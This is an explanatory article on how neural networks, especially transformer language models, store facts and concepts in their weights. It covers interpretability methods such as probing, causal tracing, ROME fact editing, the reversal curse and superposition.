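# How neural networks store knowledge in their weights, and whether that knowledge can exceed human understanding

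## What it means for a network to hold knowledge

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance the brightness values of a photograph into numbers that identify the animal in it. It consists of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and the connections between them. Every connection has a weight, or parameter, which is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Engineers choose the number of units and how they connect, but a training procedure sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions or trillions of weights, and whatever such a model has learned about French grammar or the kings of Denmark is stored in them.

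A claim that a model "knows" something is therefore a claim about its weights and what they do. It can mean several things, which are easiest to tell apart in a network small enough for a person to read its weights.

### A network of four units

Exclusive-or is a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network that connects the inputs straight to an output unit cannot compute it, because if either input alone is enough to switch the output on, both together are more than enough. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, solves the problem by adding one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output.

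In their design, each input has a weight of +1 to the hidden unit and +1 to the output, and the hidden unit has a weight of −2 to the output. A unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, which is 1.5 for the hidden unit and 0.5 for the output. With one input on, the hidden unit receives 1 and stays off, so the output receives 1 and comes on. With both on, the hidden unit receives 2 and comes on, so the output receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. The weights stay the same whichever inputs are on, but the activations, the values the units take for a particular combination of inputs, exist only while the network processes that combination.

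Training finds weights like these without a designer. It needs units that respond smoothly, so an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 replaces the hard threshold. For each example, the procedure compares the output *o* with the target *t* and computes an error, *E* = ½(*t* − *o*)². Calculus then gives the slope of the error for each weight, which is how much *E* would change if that weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The step is η · δ · *a*, where η is a fixed step size (the learning rate), δ is an error signal at the receiving end of the connection, and *a* is the activation at the sending end. For an output unit, δ = (*t* − *o*) · *o*(1 − *o*). If the output is 0.5 and the target is 0.9, δ is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. With η = 0.5 and a sending unit that is fully on (*a* = 1), the weight rises by 0.05. Hidden units have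 no targets, so each one gets its δ from the units it feeds. Their error signals are multiplied by the connecting weights and added up, and the sum is multiplied by the hidden unit's own *o*(1 − *o*). This backward pass through the network is called backpropagation. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) describes the same basic steps in language models.

In one run on exclusive-or, training produced a working network after 558 sweeps through the four cases, with weights such as −4.2, −6.4 and −9.4. This network was roughly a mirror image of the hand-built design, since its hidden unit came on when neither input was on and then kept the output off.

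In a harder task, the network had to detect whether a string of six 0s and 1s was symmetric about its middle. Training produced a solution with only two hidden units. In each, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetric string cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetric string could cancel. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this method until they studied the weights. This was a very small, early case of people learning something from a network that they had not put there.

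### One place or many

In the exclusive-or network, a single unit represents a single thing, "both inputs on". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Training readily produces distributed representations. When Rumelhart and colleagues forced eight items through three hidden units, the network learned a code in which one item was (0, 1, 0), another (1, 1, 0) and a third (½, 0, 1). No unit represented only one item. Large networks even store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

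A distributed memory holds a pattern in its weights as the ability to re-create it, whereas an ordinary computer keeps each item at an address and fetches it from there. Hinton and colleagues write that in a distributed memory "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The network re-creates a pattern when it receives a suitable cue, because the connection strengths make that pattern the likely result. Every connection helps to store many patterns. Storing a new item means changing a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones.

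When a network stores one pattern, the effects of the weight changes on related patterns do not cancel out. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the same weight changes also raise its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like onions, without a separate inference. Between unrelated items, this spillover is unwanted and is called interference. Such a network reconstructs memories when it recalls them, so the same process produces both true memories and plausible inventions, which may be indistinguishable from within the system. Hinton and colleagues had human memory in mind, but the point applies to any network that stores things this way.

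### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description used by researchers who study their inner workings. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and the layers communicate only through it.

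Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens: each of their parts, the attention heads, reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on each token's vector separately, through a wide bank of hidden units. With *h* for the stream, and leaving out some rescaling, one block of the model computes

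*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

After the last block, a final set of weights turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head typically works with 64 or 128. A feed-forward layer usually has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many units have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

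### Four things that "knowledge" can mean

In the weakest sense, a network holds knowledge if its weights carry information about something. One thing carries information about another if learning the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), measures this reduction as the uncertainty about *X* minus the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. The weights of a trained network carry information about its training data in the same way. This standard is easy to meet because nothing has to use the information.

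*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a study of the field that reverse-engineers networks, gives three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must use that information in its task, so that removing it makes performance worse. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it when the property is absent should make the model treat the property as present. The criteria come from *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), which offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

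The hidden unit in the hand-built exclusive-or network passes all three. It is on exactly when both inputs are on. Deleting it makes the network wrongly answer 1 when both inputs are on. If it is forced on when only one input is on, the output receives 1 − 2 = −1 and stays off, as it does when both inputs are on.

The third criterion distinguishes representation from information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) states that information is always true, while a representation may not be. Harding gives the example of a language model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop the criterion, arguing that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways will do well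 on the highways, and a driver who misreads a perfect map will get lost. This is a fair point about explaining behaviour, but it matters less when the question is whether a model has got something right, because that question makes sense only for a state that could have been wrong.

Knowledge can also mean the ability to apply regularities in the training examples to new inputs. This ability comes in degrees and depends on which new inputs one tries. Yetman cites BERT, a 2018 language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another partly by checking whether they used the same words. This worked on the common test sets but failed on a set designed to defeat it.

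Human understanding is different again, because it is something people have about the network or its subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt an account in which someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on a related tradition in which understanding means grasping how things connect, and argues that models themselves have something comparable. Researchers can inspect every number in a network, rerun it exactly and alter it at will, and still not know why it gives the answers it does. A shorter description is not enough either, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to follow. A further question is whether some networks use alien concepts, which people could not grasp even with good explanations.

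Many researchers use a simpler test than any of these. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao et al., 2024) defines a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. This test is practical, but it doesn't distinguish between systems that are very different internally.

### A table and a rule

A printed multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and a program that carries out long multiplication give identical answers to the table's 144 problems. Both contain the information, and the question-and-answer test cannot separate them on those problems. Only the program can answer 13 × 12, Yetman's example. The program also has intermediate states that stand for digits and carries, and a fault in one of them would produce a predictable wrong answer, whereas the table has only entries. A person can read every entry in the table without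 learning why any of them is true. The rule would explain them all, but only to someone who has it in a form they can follow, and a network that had learned the rule would still hold it as a mass of weights.

An experiment with Othello-GPT provides evidence against the view, common among critics of language models, that they are enormous lookup tables. Li and colleagues (2023) trained this small transformer on the move lists of millions of games of the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Even with a quarter of the game tree missing from its training data, the model made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which a table of seen positions could not do. The version trained on the full data made legal moves 99.99% of the time.

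A defender of the table view can instead propose approximate lookup, in which an unseen input gets the answer of its nearest stored neighbour. A translator that sorts words by shared letter pairs would put "kitty" with "kitten" and so produce *chaton*, even if "kitty" was not in its table. Yetman replies that the sorting itself relies on stored representations of the input's features. This seems right, though features as shallow as letter pairs would not let a system generalise very far. Real models reproduce some passages verbatim, as a table would, and elsewhere apply something more general.

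A network's success on new cases does not show how it works inside. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who successfully takes a new route to collect her children from school. She may have had a map in her head, tried every street in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in that town. She arrives in each case, so we would have to look inside her head to tell which method she used.

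### Reading and intervening

The basic tool for reading information from a network is a probe, a small model that takes the network's activations as input and predicts some property of what the network was processing. To find out whether the first layer of a translation system encodes the language of its input, a researcher runs many English and French sentences through the system, records that layer's activations, and trains the probe to sort them by language. If the probe does well on sentences it has not seen, the activations contain information about the language.

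A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its hidden units. Suppose the exclusive-or network had a second hidden unit that, like the first, comes on when both inputs are on, but has a weight of zero to the output. A probe could tell perfectly from the second unit whether both inputs were on, yet removing that unit would not change the network's output.

Probes can mislead researchers in two further ways. First, a powerful probe may perform computations that the network never does, so researchers keep probes small and usually linear. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, so can an adult, whereas a very clever person's success proves little about anyone else. Yetman concludes that the network could use whatever a simple probe can decode. Second, even if the network could use this information, the probe's success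 doesn't show that it does.

The probe may also have learned to detect the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes worked well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had probably learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in the original statements. A probe's failure, meanwhile, is weak evidence that the network lacks the knowledge, since a different probe might have succeeded.

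Whether a network uses a piece of information is a causal question, so researchers test it by changing the activations and observing the output. They can remove the information and see whether performance drops, or patch in activations from another input and see whether the answer changes to match that input. Wang and colleagues describe a common procedure with three runs: a clean run in which the model answers correctly, a second with noise added so that it fails, and a third that keeps the noise but restores the clean activations in one component. If the correct answer returns, that component carried information the answer depended on. Distributed storage complicates these tests because the units that carry one property also carry others, so an imprecise deletion can reduce performance for reasons unrelated to the property under study.

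A well-known case combines the two tests. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of it. After this reading step, they intervened by holding the pattern at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the model, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Later layers evidently respond to the pattern as a sign of the bridge. However, the pattern never gets close to that level in ordinary use, so the result is better evidence of what the pattern can do than of how much the model relies on it when someone asks about San Francisco.

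## How facts are stored in the weights and recalled

Activations such as the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet last only as long as one input, so the model must store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco in its weights in some form. Early researchers looked for facts in particular layers, with partial success. Later work made it less clear that a fact has a specific location, and researchers have since begun to decompose the weight matrices themselves.

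### A memory made of one matrix

A matrix can serve as a memory for pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key stands for the cue (say, the Space Needle) and the value stands for what should come back (Seattle). To store a pair, one multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a grid of products written *vk*ᵀ, and adds this grid to the matrix. For two pairs,

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ.

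Recalling a value means multiplying *W* by a key. The result is the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its own key is to the one used for recall. Similarity here is the dot product of the two keys, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

For example, suppose *W* stores two facts, with keys *k*₁ = (1, 0) and *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and values *v*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₂ = (0, 1). The dot product of *k*₁ with itself is 1, and with *k*₂ it is 0.6, so *Wk*₁ = 1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.6). The correct answer is *v*₁ = (1, 0), and the extra 0.6 comes from the second fact. Hinton and colleagues described this interference in distributed memories.

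The leak disappears if the keys are at right angles, because their dot product is then zero. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles. With 1,024 dimensions, for example, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.03. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses this fact to describe a small transformer in which one matrix of summed products stores statistics about which word tends to follow another.

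Better weights can also remove the leak. A matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns exactly (1, 0) for *k*₁ and (0, 1) for *k*₂. But in general, a matrix can be exact for only as many keys as it has input dimensions. With more keys, it can at best keep the total error small.

Training produces memories of this kind without anyone designing them. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight by η · δ · *a*. Across a whole layer, these changes form a grid of products, with the activations *a* as the key and the error signals δ as the value. A trained layer's weights are therefore its starting weights plus a very long sum of such products. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this sum to write any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples, but the finished matrix does not separate one example's contribution from another's.

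### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied this idea to language models. A feed-forward layer has two matrices with a bank of hidden units between them. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input *x* is

FF(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ,

where *f* is a simple function that, in the model they studied, replaces negative numbers with zero. The key *k*ᵢ consists of the weights coming into hidden unit *i*, and the value *v*ᵢ of the weights going out. When the input resembles the key, the unit switches on and adds its value to the residual stream. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they were a natural place to look for facts.

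The model in the study had 16 layers, with 4,096 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. For 160 randomly chosen units, Geva and colleagues found the 25 training passages that activated each unit most strongly. They asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least three of the passages. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial. For example, one unit in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers had more to do with meaning, and one unit in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

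The values were harder to read. Each one can be converted into a ranking of possible next tokens, and Geva and colleagues compared the top-ranked token with the token that followed the passage that most strongly activated the unit. In the first ten layers the two almost never matched. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far better than chance (0.0004%) but still low. A typical input activated hundreds of units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit in it. So the units do act as memories, but a fact need not be stored in any one of them. They are still fairly readable, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rates them close to the features found by a tool built to extract readable ones.

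### Tracing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the three-run procedure described earlier, which they called causal tracing, to find which parts of a model matter for a particular fact. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The researchers added the noise to the vectors for the subject's name, then restored clean activations at one token and one layer at a time to map where restoration brought the answer back.

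Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoration worked well at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction comes from there. It also worked well at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

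In a further test, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers at their noisy outputs. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did. Freezing the attention layers did not have this effect. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

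### Rewriting a fact

If this is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one of these layers. Meng and colleagues did so with a method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as the memory *W*. To obtain the key *k*\* for "Space Needle", they averaged the hidden-unit activations at the end of the name over 50 short random contexts. To obtain the value *v*\*, they searched for an output of the layer that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for altering what it predicted after "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

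*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

The term *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the gap between the new answer and the one the memory currently returns. The matrix *C* = *KK*ᵀ records which directions the other keys use, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.

The memory with two facts shows the purpose of *C*. Suppose the version that returns both values exactly should now return (0, 1) for *k*₁ instead of (1, 0), a change of (−1, 1). Adding this change times *k*₁ᵀ would correct the first fact but shift the answer for *k*₂ by 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (−0.6, 0.6). For these two keys, *C*⁻¹*k*₁ is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with *k*₁ is 1, and with *k*₂ it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Using *C*⁻¹*k*₁ in place of *k*₁ therefore corrects the first fact and leaves the second unchanged. A real layer stores far too many facts to separate them perfectly, so there the formula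 only keeps the changes to other facts small.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements to which the model had assigned a low probability. The edit made the new answer more probable than the old one essentially every time, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training, here on the new fact) succeeded just as often on the statement itself but dropped to 40.4% on similar subjects. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

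The vaccine example suggests that an edit can spread beyond the words it was built from, but it doesn't spread as far as a change of belief would in a person. Meng and colleagues noted that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs an edit separate from one for the reversed statement. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested this more systematically in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B and found that ROME edits carried over poorly to synonyms and reversed statements. It also used ROME to edit grammar, for instance making the model continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", and concluded that such edits change patterns of wording more than factual knowledge.

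### How recall proceeds

Causal tracing shows where restored information helps, but not how it travels. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how it travels in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They took about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), and blocked the last token from reading chosen earlier tokens in several neighbouring layers.

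Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which carries the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35–45% in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first, then information about the subject.

By then the subject's representation has changed a great deal. The researchers converted it into a ranking of words at each layer and checked whether the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half did. For the average of the tokens' initial vectors, the figure was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. The words for Iron Man included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Those for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok", which may be a leak between similar keys. By switching off parts of the model,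 the researchers found that the early feed-forward layers add most of this information about the subject.

In the Beats Music example, early feed-forward layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the stream at the last token of its name. Attention carries the relation, ownership, to the end of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract "Apple" from the attributes added earlier. Geva and colleagues found this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. The heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so even in these models the feed-forward layers are not the only store of facts.

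The roles of feed-forward and attention layers also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-style models, but found that facts depend more on attention in Alibaba's Qwen models. Where one model stores its facts is therefore only a rough guide to where another does.

### Finding a fact and changing it

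ROME's edits worked in the layers that causal tracing had picked out, which seemed to confirm the tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this fact by fact, tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing each one at several layers. Tracing often located facts outside layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor normally edit. If a fact's location mattered for editing, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact.

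Stronger tracing results did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. In a version of the editing task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing strength and edit success were related, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

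Some of this is a ceiling effect. Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, and edits at every other layer except the last scored above 96%, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the original fact was stored there. Edits could plausibly work at so many layers because each layer of a transformer adds to a shared stream, and a strong enough addition can override what other layers have added. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

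### Facts that work in one direction

Language models that learn a fact in one order often cannot recall it in the other. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but a model often cannot. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, each worded in 30 ways but always in the same order. After learning sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts learned with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the original order and zero in reverse. In reverse, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so even its probabilities showed no sign of the fact. Larger models,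 more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

Models also had trouble reversing real facts, though less than with invented ones. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of questions about 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who her son was. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented people because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on. Models could reverse a fact when the original statement was in the prompt.

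The matrix memory suggests why. Multiplying *W* by a key returns a value, but the same operation gives no way to get from the value back to the key. Recovering the key takes a different operation. In the two-fact example, swapping the rows and columns of *W* and multiplying by *v*₂ gives (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly *k*₂. But a network never uses its matrices in this reverse direction when it answers a question. Such a memory therefore holds the fact in both directions in the weakest sense of knowledge, information in the weights, but in only one direction by the question-and-answer test.

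Different training can largely remove the failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in text, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored zero, and that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues used every training text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, and got much better results on reversed questions. They also pointed out that most rare facts appear in only one order even across the whole internet, so more text alone will not solve the problem.

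GPT-3 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Newer training data probably includes more facts stated in both orders, and the Tom Cruise question has been discussed so widely that it is no longer a good test. The cause is still present in any model that learns mainly by predicting the next token, so the failure is most likely to persist for obscure facts.

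### Two facts in a row

Some questions require two stored facts. To name the mother of the actor who played Maverick in *Top Gun*, a model has to recall that Tom Cruise played the role and that Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. If recall works as Geva and colleagues described, the model would have trouble answering immediately, because the name "Tom Cruise" emerges in the upper layers, after the computation has passed the lower layers that would add facts about Cruise. The model would need a second copy of the fact about his mother in a later layer, or it would need to have learned the combined answer as a separate fact.

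The model can avoid this obstacle by writing out the intermediate answer. Once "Tom Cruise" is part of the text, its tokens pass through every layer, starting with the first, and the model can look up his mother as usual. Leading models now commonly write out their reasoning before answering, so the difficulty affects them mainly when they must reply immediately. Written steps are less useful for a reversed fact. A model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall the mother of each, but this works only if the list includes Tom Cruise.

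### Taking the weight matrices apart

Tracing and editing studies started from known facts and looked for the parts of a model that mattered for them. A more ambitious aim is to break the weights into meaningful pieces without deciding in advance what to look for. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

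Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each with the same simple form as a single stored pair, *vk*ᵀ. Any matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method trains the subcomponents to meet two further conditions while still adding up to the original weights. On any given input, as few subcomponents as possible should matter, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. To enforce the second condition, the training includes an adversary that searches for the removals that change the output most.

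The method produced about 10,000 subcomponents in use from 24 matrices, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to opening brackets or to forms of the verb "to be". Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also describes an edit made without any training. The researchers found a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and changed its output to the letter "o". The model then completed emoticons as shocked faces.

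The decomposition is far from complete. The model predicted text almost as well as the original when all subcomponents were switched on, but with only those the method judged important, it did no better than the original had after about 8–12% of its training. A more persistent adversary than the one used in training could still break it.

In one example, the original model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six subcomponents were enough to raise this to 0.895. They formed two pathways, one carrying forward the femaleness of "princess" and the other responding to the verb "lost". But when the adversary could switch the other subcomponents partly on or off, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust explanation needed 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published accounts of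 small circuits inside networks have the same weakness. Their own examples mostly concern grammar and punctuation in a very small model, so it is not yet clear whether the method can find a fact such as the capital of France in a large one.

### Describing single weights

Studying individual weights would be even more direct. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, and explains that superposition makes this hard because each unit takes part in several features and its contribution depends on the context. One way around this is to train a model that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections.

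Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights have a short description. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a small program to identify such places. For a weight that matters at the words "import" and "from" in code, the program checks for those two words. A description counted only if restoring the weight at the places it picked out undid at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. The description also had to keep working on ten new text samples.

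By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The true shares may be higher, because the programs could check for particular words but not for meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a perfect description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Sparse models are easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues found that making weights sparser reduces capability. They also found it hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

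### Memorised text, facts and reasoning

A coarser way of dividing the weights does work on a medium-sized model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues sorted the contents of weight matrices by curvature, meaning how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move in a given direction. The error on a passage the model has memorised word for word is very sensitive to movement in certain directions. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so each is nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a large body of text. Directions that matter for many different inputs stay curved in the average.

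The researchers therefore removed the flattest directions from the feed-forward matrices of three layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They chose passages that the model could continue word for word from the opening. It did so for 99.9% of them before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its performance on other tasks depended strongly on the kind of task.

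| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recalling facts lies between recitation and reasoning, and accuracy fell less on common facts than on rare ones. The model's accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed, while its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Apparently, frequently repeated facts come to rely on directions that many other inputs share, while rare facts rely on directions of their own.

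The losses in arithmetic are harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised sums as it memorised passages, or it may have a general procedure for addition that needs narrow and precise directions. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, because removing a direction affects a stored answer and a delicate calculation in much the same way.

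## How concepts and learned procedures are represented

Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether OLMo-2 adds numbers by recalling stored sums or by following a procedure. Telling these apart requires knowing how the model represents numbers and what it does with them. Models also apply concepts such as "written in French" to text they have never processed before, and explaining this requires knowing how they represent those concepts. On the simplest account, each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space.

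### Features as directions

On this account, a model represents a feature by adding a particular vector to its activations, and the more strongly the feature is present, the more of the vector it adds. With *fᵢ* for the value of feature *i* and *wᵢ* for its direction, the activations are

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of *h* with the feature's direction. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that representing features as directions suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication.

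Features can be read exactly only if their directions are at right angles to one another, as with the keys of a matrix memory. This would limit a model with a few thousand dimensions to a few thousand features. A model can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to store three features in two dimensions. It can space them evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

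*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, then *h* = (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be zero. A threshold called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects both.

The scheme fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally present, their vectors cancel and *h* = (0, 0), the same as when none is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that no method of reading *h* can tell these two cases apart.

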